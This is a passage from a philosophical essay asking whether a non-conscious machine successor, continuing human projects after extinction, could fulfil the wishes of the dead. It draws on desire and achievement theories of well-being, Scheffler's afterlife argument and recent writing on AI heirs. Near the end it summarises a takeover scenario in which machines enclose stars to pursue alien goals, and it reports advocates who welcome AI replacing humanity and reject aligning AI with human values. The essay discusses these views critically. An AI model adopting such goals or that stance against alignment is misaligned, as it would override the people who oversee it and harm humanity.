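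I think the father's own effort makes the difference. He tried to bring up his children well, and the son's thefts show that this attempt partly failed because of how he went about it. The avalanche doesn't show this. Confucius likewise attempted nothing whose success depended on Parfit's cheek. On this reading, a later event can bear on how well a life went when it determines how something the person *did* turned out. This covers the wishes most relevant to a successor, which can do little more for the mathematician than carry on what she started. It doesn't cover every wish about one's own life, since the wish not to be deceived concerns what others do to us.

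### Where to draw the line

Douglas Portmore doubts that any plausible version of the desire-fulfilment theory can allow for posthumous harm. The first of his two arguments is that the theory must count only desires that pertain to one's own life, and that nobody has given a plausible account of these desires that includes, for example, the desire for fame after death. A limit strict enough to exclude the desire for the stranger's recovery may also exclude every desire about what happens after we die.

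Overvold counts only desires for events that require the person to exist when they occur. This excludes Parfit's wish for the stranger's recovery, since the stranger can recover whether or not Parfit exists, but it also excludes every wish about what happens after one's death. Overvold was happy with this, because he couldn't see how something that happens after we cease to exist could contribute to our self-interest. He already disbelieved in posthumous benefit when he defended the restriction, so his theory is poor evidence against it. Heathwood concludes more generally that we can't simply find out which theory of well-being is true and then use it to decide whether the dead can be harmed, because we may need a view about the dead to choose the theory.

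Overvold's limit also lets in desires that it should probably exclude. I can't do my duty unless I exist, so if I want to do my duty even though it will harm me terribly, his theory counts fulfilling that desire as good for me. Barrett thinks this alone shows that the limit is in the wrong place.

Heathwood considers two limits that would let some posthumous wishes count, using the example of Zed, who wants to be cremated. Parfit's limit counts only desires that are about the person who has them. What happens to Zed's remains is intuitively about Zed, whereas the stranger's recovery isn't about Parfit. The other limit counts aims rather than desires. Zed has done something to bring about his cremation, if only by telling people what he wants, but Parfit did nothing to help the stranger.

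This second limit gives Portmore a definite answer, but it seems too easy to satisfy. If telling people is enough, the mathematician could make the settlement of the stars one of her aims by writing a letter to a newspaper. It seems odd that one letter could determine whether the settlement benefits her. A defender could reply that the benefit grows with the effort, so she would gain almost nothing if all she did was write a letter. That seems right to me, but it implies that what matters is how much of herself she put into the aim.

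Other critics think Parfit's own limit is too strict. In *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"* (2020), Heathwood says that the problem of remote desires, which the stranger illustrates, still has no generally accepted solution. He offers the example of a sports fan against the success theory. Many fans want their team to win as strongly as they want things in their own lives, and being a fan may be just as important to who they are. A win seems like a good thing in the fan's life, even though the wish was about the team. If Heathwood is right, perhaps somebody who cared about space exploration as much as fans care about football could benefit when the machines reach another star.

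But fans usually watch the match. Suppose that a fan dies at half-time with his team losing, and the team goes on to win. Some people will still say that his life went better than if the team had lost. I find this much less obvious than in the original case, where it is hard not to picture him celebrating. The successor's case is like that of the fan who dies at half-time, because the people whose wishes it fulfils will already be dead.

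Barrett proposes a different way to limit the theory. He thinks philosophers have overlooked a feature of desires, namely *for whose sake* we have them. He writes the full relation as

D(A, x, s, t),

which means that person A desires that x be the case, with strength s, for the sake of t. A father can want his daughter to win an award for her sake, or he can want it for his own. The person, the award and the strength of the desire may be the same in both cases, but there is clearly a difference. On Barrett's view, I benefit only from getting what I want for my own sake, and I benefit more the more strongly I want it. Parfit wanted the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, so the recovery was no benefit to Parfit.

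Barrett leaves open whether a desire must last until it is fulfilled, so his theory allows that people can benefit after death but doesn't establish that they do. On his theory, whether the mathematician benefits also depends on whether she wanted a proof for her own sake or for the sake of mathematics. People who want intelligence to reach the stars usually want this for the sake of later generations, or for nobody's sake in particular, in which case fulfilling the wish doesn't benefit them. But someone could want it for her own sake, and Barrett's theory would then count a wish that Parfit's leaves out.

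Portmore's second argument, which he thinks more important, is that a plausible theory must count only desires whose fulfilment doesn't depend on the future. This makes surprisingly little difference for the living. A woman of forty who wants to publish a novel by fifty will probably still want to have published it when she is fifty, and the later desire can count. The dead have no later desires, so the restriction excludes all their wishes about what happens after death, whatever distinctions we draw among them.

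Whether we need such a strong restriction depends largely on what we say about people who change their minds, like the boy who wants to ride a roller coaster at fifty. As I argued earlier, the grown man's indifference seems a good enough reason to ignore the boy's wish, without a general ban on desires about the future. Asker (2024), in *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires*, distinguishes two versions of the problem and argues that Boonin's solution deals with only one of them. Asker instead modifies the principle that links desires to harm. If some such change works, Portmore's first argument is the one that matters for the successor, because it is about which wishes survive.

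### Achievement instead of desire

Later events might affect how well a person's life went through their beliefs and pleasures, as well as through their desires. Suppose false beliefs are bad for people. Heathwood points out that an actor who dies believing that Quentin Tarantino will win an Oscar next year then has one more bad thing in his life if Tarantino loses. Fred Feldman has described a form of hedonism on which only pleasure is good for us, but its value depends partly on whether what we are pleased about is true. On that theory, someone who enjoyed the thought that intelligence would reach the stars will have had a better life if it does.

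I don't think this is much of an argument for the successor. A pessimist who died certain that nothing would outlast humanity would be right if humanity ended without a successor and wrong if machines carried on its projects. It would be strange to judge the two futures by counting optimists and pessimists.

Achievement is more promising. Keller (2004) defends the view that achieving one's goals makes one's life go better in one respect, whether or not the goals are rational or valuable. Thomas Scanlon counts only rational goals. Both views require more than wanting something. Portmore (2007), in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, explains that to have something as a goal, I must intend to bring it about through my own efforts, and to achieve it, my efforts must be part of what brings it about. If I start a company to get rich and it goes bankrupt, but an uncle dies and leaves me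 millions, I have become rich without achieving my goal.

The same distinction applies to the mathematician. If the machines found her notebooks, verified her main lemma and supplied the missing half of the argument, the finished proof would be partly her achievement. They might instead never open the notebooks and prove the conjecture by a method she had never imagined. She would then have what she wanted, but her work would have contributed nothing to it.

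Keller thinks that an achievement adds more to a life when the person has put more productive effort into it. Portmore objects that some effort is merely tedious. Suppose someone can read either all of Hemingway or all of Tolstoy, and the two are equally long, difficult and rewarding. Hemingway's works fill more volumes, and the library lends only five at a time, so reading him takes more trips. It would be silly to choose Hemingway for the extra walking, but Keller's principle implies that the reader would be better off doing so.

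Portmore thinks what matters is how much a person has sacrificed. He imagines two athletes who train equally hard for an Olympic medal. Fred is a loner who loves training more than anything. Greg dislikes training and hates being away from his wife and children, and he puts up with it only because he might win. If both fail, Greg will have missed that time with his family for nothing, while Fred will have spent those years as he wanted. So Greg has more to gain from winning, or more to lose from failing.

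This leads Portmore to his Not-for-Naught View. People make a self-sacrifice when they knowingly choose something worse for themselves to raise the chance of an end they want. If the sacrifice helps bring about an end that makes it worthwhile by their own standards, the end *redeems* the sacrifice, and that redemption is itself good for them.

Portmore's example is Dr. Smith, who spends most of her adult life looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. She neglects her family, and she has to work in secret and forgo the recognition she deserves because her research involves the illegal use of fetal stem cells. She finds a cure, but has a heart attack on the way to publish it. The first person to reach her is a radical opponent of abortion, who calls an ambulance and then destroys the only records. She dies a few days later. She made a great discovery, but her goal was to cure people, and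 she would not have made the sacrifices for the discovery alone. Portmore therefore concludes that her sacrifices went unredeemed, which was a terrible misfortune for her.

This view does not require the redeeming event to happen while the person is alive. Portmore compares the event to rain that makes yesterday's forecast true. So even if he is right that desire theories rule out posthumous harm, his own account of sacrifice seems to allow it.

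That room is limited, however, because on Portmore's view redeeming a sacrifice can at most make up for it. If the mathematician lost 10 units of well-being (an invented number) by doing her research, a finished proof could restore at most 10 by redeeming that sacrifice. A mathematician who had enjoyed every day of the work would gain nothing in this way, though the proof might still benefit her as an achievement. This cap fits the weak claim that the machines' future is less bad, but it means that machines could not benefit the dead without limit by redeeming their sacrifices.

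We also have to ask whether people would have thought their sacrifices worth making if they had known the outcome. Suppose that Dr. Smith's records survived and the machines used them to perfect her cure. Nobody would be left to take it, so her sacrifices would remain unredeemed. The mathematician is in a better position, because a proof can be correct even if nobody is alive to benefit from it. But if she had known that the proof would arrive three hundred years after the last human being died, she might have worked less on it, though other mathematicians would have worked just as hard.

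### Testing the five wishes

We can now see how the main theories treat the mathematician's wishes.

| Wish | Unrestricted theory | Success theory | Barrett's theory | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody proves her conjecture | Counts | Only if her work contributes | Depends on her reasons | Only if her work contributes |
| Somebody completes her own proof | Counts | Counts | Usually counts | Counts if her half is part of the result |
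| Her children flourish | Counts | Only as a success or failure of her parenting | Usually doesn't count | Only if her efforts contribute |
| Her town's library survives | Counts | Only if she helped to build or save it | Usually doesn't count | Only if her efforts contribute |
| Intelligence spreads to other stars | Counts | Almost never counts | Usually doesn't count | Almost never counts |

On ordinary hedonism and on Overvold's theory, none of the five matters once she is dead. I based the entries under the success theory on Parfit's examples, and the first is debatable. She posed the conjecture and spent thirty years on it, so a proof by anybody may feel like the success of her work. But if the machines' proof doesn't draw on anything she did, it's hard to say what part of her work succeeded. The proof didn't make her guess correct either, since the conjecture was true before anyone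 proved it.

The wish about her half-finished proof is the best case for the successor, but even this case depends on exactly what she wanted. In the plain ending, the proof stays unfinished because a disease killed everyone who could have finished it. That looks more like the avalanche than like bad parenting. If she wanted above all to do good mathematics, the disease doesn't change whether she did. If she wanted her work to lead to a proof, the plain ending defeats her wish, just as the destruction of the records defeated Dr. Smith's, although neither woman made a mistake.

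Children are the standard example in discussions of posthumous harm, but the successor can do very little for the mathematician's children, because they and any later descendants are dead by the time the machines start work. The machines could help only indirectly. If completing her daughter's unfinished symphony made the daughter's life go better, it would also help fulfil the mother's wish that her daughter flourish. On the unrestricted theory, completing that one symphony could benefit a long line of ancestors who had all hoped their descendants would do well, which seems to me another reason to doubt the theory.

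Whether the library's survival or the journey to another star bears on how well a person's life went depends on who had the wish. A librarian who spent her career saving the collection from damp and budget cuts can claim its survival as partly her own success, which an ordinary reader can't. An engineer whose engine the machines still use might have a small share in their reaching another star. The mathematician only hoped that somebody would get there, and nearly everyone who has had hopes for the distant future is in the same position. On the success theory, those hopes add nothing to their lives when they come true.

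So on the success theory, the best-known theory that allows posthumous benefit, the successor could do much less for the dead than on the unrestricted theory. It would do the most good by searching the archives for half-finished proofs, dictionaries and symphonies and completing them in a way that used their makers' work. Settling the galaxy would benefit hardly anyone who had ever lived. Even completing unfinished works would leave out most people, who put their efforts into fields, houses and children and left no manuscript to finish.

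## Whether a successor without consciousness can fulfil human wishes

Suppose that after humans go extinct, machines without consciousness find a mathematician's half-finished proof and complete it correctly. Is her wish fulfilled if nobody will ever read the proof and experience understanding it, as she once hoped to?

Desire-fulfilment theorists count a wish as fulfilled if what the person wanted is the case. This differs from the everyday sense, in which fulfilling a wish usually means pleasing somebody, and machines can hardly please the dead. If villagers want the road to a quarry closed, for example, a landslide can fulfil their wish although it feels nothing. So a successor's lack of experience doesn't in itself stop it from fulfilling human wishes. That lack matters only if experience was part of what people wanted, or a condition of their wanting it.

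### Four kinds of wish

Some wishes can be fulfilled in a world without conscious experience. A proof is complete when each step follows from the earlier ones, a monument survives if it is still standing, and a dictionary whose editors died before they reached the letter S is finished once the remaining entries are written. Wishes for these outcomes would fail if humanity died out and left no successor, but non-conscious machines could fulfil them. The argument for the successor depends mainly on wishes of this kind.

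Other wishes are about somebody's experience. Parents want their children to be happy, and would not settle for children who only behaved as if they were. A composer wants people to enjoy her music. The machines could play it every night, but nobody would enjoy it. Her wish fails just as it does in the plain ending, so the machines have not made the end of humanity any less bad for her.

The machines could solve this problem by creating people. If humans wanted there to be happy children, machines that act on human wishes have a reason to create some, perhaps from stored embryos. But the welfare of those people would then be a much better reason to prefer the machines' civilization than anything it did for the dead. The successor discussed here never creates people, so it leaves one of the most common human wishes unfulfilled.

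A third kind of wish is conditional. A widow may want fresh flowers on her husband's grave for as long as anyone still misses him. She probably doesn't want anyone to keep replacing them for ten thousand years after that.

Finally, some wishes are better fulfilled if nothing follows humanity. Altshuler points out in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife* that the project of saving the African rhino from destruction by humans might become more urgent if people stopped having children, because it would then have a clear end in sight. Once the last human dies, no human can harm a rhino again, so the conservationists succeed if nothing follows humanity.

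A non-conscious successor could harm rhinos by mining the savannah, or save them by deflecting an asteroid that would have killed them all. It may therefore help fulfil a wish that rhinos survive, but it would work against a wish that wild animals be left to themselves. It could also work against wishes about human artefacts. Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his unpublished manuscripts, but Brod published them. If humanity died out without a successor, the last copies would rot, which is roughly what Kafka asked for. A successor that maintained human archives would keep them legible indefinitely, against his request.

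Some of these wishes conflict, so no successor can fulfil them all. If some people hoped that intelligence would settle Mars and others hoped that Mars would stay untouched, the machines cannot fulfil both wishes. The plain ending disappoints the first group but satisfies the second, so even that future fulfils some human wishes.

### What happens when a condition fails

Conditional wishes are easy to confuse with other kinds because people express them in the same words. Suppose a songwriter says she wants people's great-grandchildren to be singing her songs in a hundred years. By then everyone is dead, and machines sing the songs to one another. Whether this gives her any of what she wanted depends on which of three wishes she had.

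| What the songwriter wants | Plain ending | Machines sing, with nobody to enjoy it |
|---|---|---|
| Her songs are sung | Fails | Comes true |
| Her songs are sung to people who enjoy them | Fails | Fails |
| If there are people to enjoy them, her songs are sung | Lapses | Lapses |

A wish lapses when its condition fails, and it is then neither fulfilled nor frustrated. Similarly, if two friends bet on a horse and the organisers cancel the race, the bet is void and neither friend has won or lost.

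The songwriter's third wish, that if there are people, they sing her songs, doesn't apply when there are no people. Someone trained in logic might object that the wish comes true, because textbook logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. But it would be absurd to tell the songwriter that a disease has granted her wish by killing everybody. Her wish is like that of a father who wants his son to have an umbrella if it rains. On a dry day, the father doesn't get what he wanted, but he isn't disappointed if the umbrella is at home either.

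If most wishes about the future lapsed when humanity died out, extinction without a successor would frustrate far fewer of them than it seems to, and a successor would have far fewer to fulfil. Extinction could still harm the people who had those wishes. Someone who wants her songs sung if there are people to enjoy them usually also wants there to be people. But that second wish fails with or without a machine successor, so it gives her no reason to prefer having one.

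A successor can frustrate wishes that would otherwise have lapsed. Suppose a novelist dies halfway through a detective story. She doesn't mind whether anybody finishes it, but if anybody does, she wants the butler to be innocent. If humanity dies out without a successor, nobody writes the last chapters and her wish lapses. If machines write them and make the butler guilty, they frustrate her wish. They can avoid this by reading her notes carefully, if she left any. Many authors have similar wishes about translations, and so do composers about performances.

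### Whether people want things to last or valuing to go on

People seldom mention the condition that somebody be there to care, because they seldom imagine that it could fail. In *The Afterlife*, the lectures behind his book *Death and the Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler (2012), a philosopher at New York University, describes a case in which it does. He uses "afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after one's own death. He asks his audience to suppose that they will each live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die.

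Scheffler thinks few of us would dismiss this on the grounds that we wouldn't be there. He expects that we would feel grief and dismay, and that many of our projects would seem less worth pursuing. He concludes that we care about more than our own experiences. He also thinks there is "something approaching a conceptual connection" between valuing a thing and wanting it to last. He offers these as conjectures about himself and anyone who shares his attitudes, however many people that may be.

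Scheffler's claim about valuing supports the argument for the successor less than it first seems to. People who value a library want it to last, and machines could preserve it. But the asteroid destroys the library, its readers and the whole practice of caring about books. We can't infer from our dismay at losing all of them how much we would mind losing the readers and the caring while the building and its contents survived, as they do in the machines' future.

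In her reply to Scheffler, *Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?* (2013), Seana Shiffrin thinks the asteroid dismays us mainly because it would end the human practice of "acting on reasons and of valuing", and less because it would destroy particular valuable things. Some valuable things ought to end, including our own lives, and later generations may reasonably come to value different things. In her view, the asteroid is so dispiriting because valuable things would disappear "for no reason or for bad reasons".

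Shiffrin then imagines that humanity dies out and is succeeded by another rational species, which has its own values but appreciates what we valued and why. She finds this less troubling than the asteroid scenario. She also imagines discovering that aliens created humanity very recently and planted the evidence of our long history. She thinks this would be unsettling, but not nearly as bad as learning that we had no future. If she is right, even a perfect archive would preserve only our past, which matters less than the future we would lose.

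Would the machines count as Shiffrin's other species? They act on something very like reasons. They mend the library roof because damp ruins paper and because people had wanted the books kept, so the books don't vanish for no reason. Whether they value the library is less clear. According to Scheffler, people who value something believe it is valuable, treat facts about it as reasons for action, and are liable to feel emotions about it that seem to them deserved. A reader who values the library is upset when it floods, while the machines would only start the pumps. On Scheffler's definition, therefore, a successor without emotions would maintain what people valued without valuing it.

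Someone who mainly wanted the books to survive can be content with a non-conscious successor that preserves them, but someone who hoped, like Shiffrin, that valuing would go on has much less to be content with. Both attitudes seem ordinary, and the same person may mainly want cathedrals to survive but want jazz to go on being valued.

### What people would want if they knew

Almost nobody has ever considered whether they wanted their projects to continue in a world without conscious experience. One way to interpret their wishes is to ask what they would have wanted if they had known all the relevant facts.

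A successor without consciousness clearly cannot fulfil some human wishes, because their purpose is to benefit people. Scheffler's main example is cancer research. He thinks the asteroid would threaten it because a cure may be a long way off and because most of a cure's value lies in sparing large numbers of people over a long time. As with Dr. Smith's cure, machines that made the drug when no patients were left would satisfy the wording of the researcher's wish but not its purpose. Similarly, a man may want the 9.15 train to arrive on time because he expects his daughter to be on it. If she caught an earlier train, he gets nothing he cared about when the 9.15 arrives on time.

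Art is a harder case. Harry Frankfurt, another of Scheffler's commentators, thought it obvious that producing a marvellous painting could be enormously satisfying to the artist even if nobody would be around to admire it beyond the thirty days. Altshuler replies by imagining Frankfurt on an island with a quill and a scroll, certain that the sea will swallow the island soon after his death, before any explorer can find it. Altshuler suspects that most of us would not write philosophy in that position, even if we still thought philosophy valuable in itself. He distinguishes valuing a thing from valuing the activity of producing it, and thinks an achievement is in an important sense incomplete without an audience, though the audience may be imaginary.

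Altshuler's distinction supports the case for the successor more than his example weakens it. Frankfurt might stop writing on the island because writing is hard work, but still prefer that his essay exist. The machines do the work, so the right question is what people would want if it took no effort from them. Suppose that on the last day of her life the mathematician can flick a switch that starts the machines working on her proof. She knows that the switch harms nobody and that nobody will ever read the result with understanding. If she flicks it, she wanted the proof for its own sake, but if she sees no reason to, she probably wanted it for future mathematicians.

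Many mathematicians would probably flick the switch, and fewer songwriters would, though this is only a guess. One weakness of the test is that a mathematician might flick the switch out of a slight preference for tidiness, which would hardly show that the finished proof mattered to her.

Theorists also disagree about whether to count the desires people actually have or only those they would have if fully informed. Suppose the mathematician wanted the proof until she died, but would have lost interest if she had known that nobody would read it. A theorist who counts actual desires should say that the machines fulfilled her wish, while one who counts only fully informed desires should say that they did nothing for her. The second answer seems better in this case, because her wish rested on a false belief about who would read the proof, just as the father's wish rested on a false belief about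 the train.

There may be no answer to whether a non-conscious successor could fulfil the wishes of people who died long ago. A medieval mason wanted the cathedral to stand for ever and people to go on praying in it, and he never had a reason to separate the two. If machines repaired the roof for a million years and played recorded plainsong every morning, it may be indeterminate whether he got half of what he wanted or none of it. Asking what he would have said if he had been fully informed doesn't help much, because a mason who knew about non-conscious machines and the extinction of his species would have been a very different man. Many human wishes are probably indeterminate in this way, and a defender of the successor shouldn't count them all as fulfilled.

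### Remembering, honouring and appreciating

Many wishes about what happens after death concern other people's attitudes. We want others to remember us, respect our last requests and think well of our work. Whether non-conscious machines can do these things depends on what people care about in each.

Scheffler observes that many people feel that to be "gone" is really to be forgotten. He thinks that if people who know and care about us survive, we have a place in the future, which then seems "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers. The survival of a community or nation does something similar even for those whom nobody will remember personally, because it lets them think they would still be at home if they somehow came back.

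This suggests testing the machines' future by imagining that someone returns to it. She would find her own language in use, and perhaps her name in a catalogue. The machines might even greet her politely and tell her what had become of her work. But she would have no company, because the machines are not conscious. The successor preserves much that would be familiar to her, but it is hard to believe that people who wanted to be remembered were hoping for this.

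Remembering someone can mean keeping information about her, which a machine does very well, or thinking of her and missing her. The machines can therefore fulfil a man's wish that future historians get his dates right, but not his hope that somebody will miss him.

Honouring a dead person's wishes looks more promising, since it is largely a matter of conduct. A solicitor can carry out a client's will while thinking about something else, and the client still gets exactly what he asked for, so honouring a wish doesn't require any particular feeling at the time. The solicitor, unlike a non-conscious machine, is at least capable of feeling something for her client, but few people care about this when they draw up a will. They want their money to go to the right person. Honouring somebody as a mark of esteem is different. A town that puts up a statue expresses its respect for the person, and if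 respect involves feeling, a statue put up by the machines would not express respect.

The word "appreciate" is ambiguous too. Appreciating a song usually means enjoying it, but appreciating a proof can mean recognising that it is correct and original, and machines could be better at this than any human referee. A mathematician who wanted competent judges to confirm her lemma would get something very close to what she wanted. Altshuler thinks our work is worthy of honour partly because others honour it. If so, it matters a good deal to the dead whether a machine's assessment counts as honour or only as an accurate report.

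A defender of the successor might appeal to the unconscious emotions that Mogensen thinks possible. Machines that had them could be upset about the flooded library in some sense, which would bring them closer to valuing it as Scheffler understands valuing. But they might then also have welfare of their own, which the comparison between the two futures rules out. The defender therefore can't use unconscious emotions to explain how the machines could fulfil someone's wish to be missed, then assume the machines lack those emotions when counting who benefits.

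### What writers on machine heirs assume about consciousness

Philosophers have proposed machine heirs before, though usually for reasons other than the wishes of the dead. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) recommend that if climate change or an incurable virus is about to wipe out humanity, we build humanoid robots to preserve some of what is valuable about us. Each robot would copy a particular person's memories, voice, tastes and purposes, and should also tend to appreciate what humans appreciate. Lavazza and Vilaça's model is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which the mother of a sick girl hopes that a robot, Klara, will learn to take her daughter's place.

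Lavazza and Vilaça would prefer conscious heirs but doubt that we could build them in time. They require only that the heirs be conscious or rational, and they think the robots probably wouldn't be conscious in the way we are. They concede that much of the world's value would then be lost. Still, they think the robots would have a new, "intermediate" kind of value, less than that of conscious beings but more than that of tools. They give two main reasons. The robots could behave morally without moral motives, as when Klara gives up one of her own components to help the girl. And the robots might restart life from chemicals, or speed up the evolution of simple organisms until beings like us existed again.

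Neither reason adds much to the case for a successor that remains alone. Restarting life would be valuable because conscious creatures would live again, and Klara's sacrifice is admirable because a girl might get better. If nothing is good or bad for any of the robots, one robot's sacrifice for another preserves a machine but benefits no one. Lavazza and Vilaça also imagine that our knowledge could be a gift to visiting extraterrestrials, but this too depends on someone being there to receive it.

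Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, accepts that the proposal for a non-conscious successor is coherent. On a popular theory, a person survives as long as a strong enough chain of memories, beliefs and desires continues. If machines could have such states without conscious experience, a person might survive as a machine that felt nothing. If knowledge and fulfilled desires are good for people in themselves, this survival might be good for the person. Erler is not persuaded by all of these assumptions.

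Erler then asks how many of us would want extra years of life in a state like sleepwalking, completely unaware of what we were doing. The sleepwalker might acquire encyclopaedic knowledge or complete an ambitious novel, but no one, including him, would ever consciously read it. Erler thinks few people would choose this. He also describes a world full of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, that keep advancing science and culture with no conscious observer, and he doubts that it would have much value.

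Most people will probably agree with Erler about the sleepwalking, but the two futures present a slightly different choice. A novelist might be horrified by the prospect of her own body typing unconsciously for forty years, yet be happy for a machine to write her last chapter. Erler's example is therefore better evidence about the value of unconscious survival than about the value of finished projects. His own conclusion is moderate. He says that our reasons for creating heirs would be "much stronger" if we could assume that they were conscious, which leaves room for weak reasons if they are not.

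In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher argues that creating such offspring could give our own lives more meaning, partly because they could supply the collective afterlife that Scheffler describes. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he explains that the inhabitants of this afterlife need not be biologically human. It would be enough for them to resemble us in personhood, goals and aspirations. A non-conscious successor can have goals copied from ours, but whether it can be a person is disputed, so Danaher's definition does not settle whether such a successor could belong to the collective afterlife.

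Some engineers might want to build machines that reliably lack experience. Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, proposes designing neural networks so that theories of consciousness apply to them as little as possible. One method is to make a network more like a lookup table, which matches each input to a stored answer in a single step and has almost no inner workings that could be the basis of experience. Hoel thinks that provably non-conscious AI would be safer. He writes that such systems could protect the "ultimate value" of consciousness but never possess it, so neither they nor their admirers would have a motive to replace humanity with a successor species.

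These machines come closest to the non-conscious successor, but Hoel wants them as helpers for living people. He also wants them to believe, with justification, that they aren't conscious, so that they see no point in defending their own existence for its own sake. It is hard to see why such a machine would carry on after the last human died, since nothing it recognised as ultimately valuable would be left unless it had animals to look after. Otherwise, it would continue only if it also treated the wishes of the dead as reasons, and Hoel's proposal doesn't instruct it to do that.

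His paper also raises a practical difficulty for people who want conscious heirs. Researchers have tried to estimate how likely it is that an AI system is conscious by combining many theories, and Hoel reports that recent estimates can range from 1 to 80 percent depending on the assumptions. The last generation might therefore die without knowing whether their successors were conscious. On a desire-fulfilment theory, this ignorance wouldn't affect whether their wish for conscious heirs was fulfilled, but it would make such heirs very difficult to choose.

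*Losing the Future*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes a much bleaker civilization of machines. Ten thousand years from now, the machines have enclosed every star within ten thousand light years to harvest its energy, and "nobody and nothing is happy about this". The supplement guesses that efficient thought doesn't require consciousness, much as the computer Deep Blue played chess well without it. It puts the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at significantly less than 50 percent, though it says this number is made up.

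The machines in the supplement differ from the successor considered here because they pursue strange goals of their own, such as making as many tiny titanium cubes as possible, and nearly everything that people had wanted fails. Our horror at that future isn't a fair objection to machines that finish proofs and look after libraries. But the supplement also describes a good future, in which galaxies are full of beings who care about one another and have fun, and it treats even a universe packed with tiny brains in constant pleasure as a tragedy by comparison. If people want that good future, a successor without experience fulfils almost none of what they want.

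Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium in New York in September 2025, attended by some people who welcome that replacement. Its organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and asked whether we should let AI carry the flame further and have experiences of bliss that we can't imagine. Even this argument requires a conscious successor, because machines that felt nothing could not carry the flame or experience bliss.

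Another attendee, a researcher from a major AI company, required less of a successor. He told Vox's reporter that it was fine if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human text and so the human spirit would in some sense live on. This is close to the idea that a successor could be worth having because it continues what people began, and he didn't mention consciousness. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the effective accelerationism movement, wants the universe to produce ever more intelligent systems and has written that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". His view doesn't commit him to non-conscious heirs, since a silicon mind might be conscious, but it doesn't support the argument from wishes either. Vox reports that people in this camp think it wrong even to align AI systems with human values, whereas the successor in that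 argument exists to act on those values.

Whether ordinary people would want a non-conscious successor is partly an empirical question. Vox asserts that most people are "definitely not okay" with AI replacing humanity, but cites no survey. *Valuing the "afterlife"* (2023) notes in its abstract that our behaviour suggests we value future generations very little, although Scheffler argues that we value them more than we realise. A poll about replacement wouldn't settle the matter, because someone could object strongly to machines replacing living people but still want them to finish the dictionary if a disease were going to kill everyone anyway. A useful survey would describe an extinction that the machines did not cause and ask people whether they would prefer that machines continue humanity's projects afterwards or that nothing does. It would tell half the respondents that the machines were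 conscious and the other half that they weren't.

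## Whether fulfilling past preferences makes an outcome better

Suppose the mathematician's life goes better if the machines complete her half-finished proof than if it stays unfinished. To compare the two futures, we still need to ask whether the whole history of the world is better because she got what she wanted. There is a short argument that it is.

### The same people in both futures

1. The machines' future and the plain ending contain exactly the same people, who have the same experiences up to the same last day.
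2. The machines' future is better for some of these people, because it fulfils wishes that bear on how well their lives went.
3. It is worse for none of them.
4. If two outcomes contain the same people, and one is better for some of them and worse for none, it is the better outcome.
5. So the machines' future is better than the plain ending.

Step 4 is a version of the Pareto principle, which is among the least controversial principles in ethics. A strict egalitarian might object that the machines help only people who left notebooks, which widens the gap between mathematicians and farmers. But this egalitarian would have to prefer that nobody finish the proof, even though finishing it would not make the farmers worse off.

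The argument also avoids the disputed question of whether it is good to create happy people, since neither the machines' future nor the plain ending contains anyone extra. Many philosophers are drawn to neutrality, the idea that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, sets out a restricted version. If a couple doesn't have a third child, the world is exactly as good as it would have been with the child, provided that no other outcome would have been better still for that child. Roberts thinks an argument by John Broome shows why neutrality needs some such restriction. Suppose the couple could give the child either a decent life or a wonderful one. If each were exactly as good as having no child, they would be exactly as good as each other, but the wonderful life is better for the child.

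Hedonists and Epicureans will reject step 2. It seems Peter Singer would too, though he was once a prominent defender of the view that morality is about fulfilling preferences. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, reports that Singer now thinks only consciously experienced events matter.

Some wishes are better fulfilled in the plain ending, such as Kafka's wish that nobody keep his manuscripts. One such wish makes step 3 false, and step 4 doesn't cover outcomes that are better for some people and worse for others. The success theory rules out many of these counterexamples. On that theory, people who merely hoped that Mars would stay untouched lose nothing when the machines settle it, just as people who merely hoped for the settlement gain nothing. Kafka's wish still counts because it was about his own work, but the machines could fulfil it by deleting his manuscripts.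 Step 3 would hold for a successor that did only what nobody had a stake in preventing.

If the machines are less careful, the defender can instead claim that the gains outweigh the losses. But this requires a way to compare the strength of different people's wishes, and it relies on a more disputed principle than step 4.

Step 4 also assumes that we judge outcomes over all of time, as we normally do when we compare histories. Suppose that a thousand years ago raiders killed everyone in a remote valley, and that the killing had no effect on anything that happens today. A history without the raid would be better, even though it would look the same from now on. Someone who looked only at what happens after the last human death would find nobody there in either future, and might conclude that neither is better for anyone. But this leaves out the earlier lives, and if later events can affect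 how well those lives went, the later events matter too.

### Wishes that nobody holds any longer

Even philosophers who think that only preferences matter have trouble deciding how to treat past preferences. Preference utilitarians hold that we should fulfil people's preferences as far as possible, giving stronger ones more weight. In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen asks whether past preferences should count as much as present ones, so that when two conflict, the stronger one prevails. He considers three answers (never, always and sometimes) and is dissatisfied with all of them.

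The simplest argument that fulfilling past preferences never makes an outcome better is that a preference can't be fulfilled once it no longer exists. Rønnow-Rasmussen thinks it can. He follows Richard Brandt, who held that fulfilling a desire just means that the desired event occurs, and he points out that we understand what it means to carry out a deathbed wish.

Another reason for answering "never" is that only the pleasure people feel when they see their preferences fulfilled has value. The dead feel no pleasure, so their preferences don't count. But many preferences of the living wouldn't count either. Rønnow-Rasmussen wants his daughters to be happy whether or not he ever knows it, and on this view his wish would count only if he found out and was pleased. It is also hard to see why this kind of pleasure should matter when the pleasure of a warm bath does not.

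He argues against "always" with the example of Tom, who has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. Tom's sister once strongly opposed selling, but now mildly favours it. If only the strength of a preference matters, Tom should keep the house because of what his sister used to want, despite what she wants now, which most people would find absurd.

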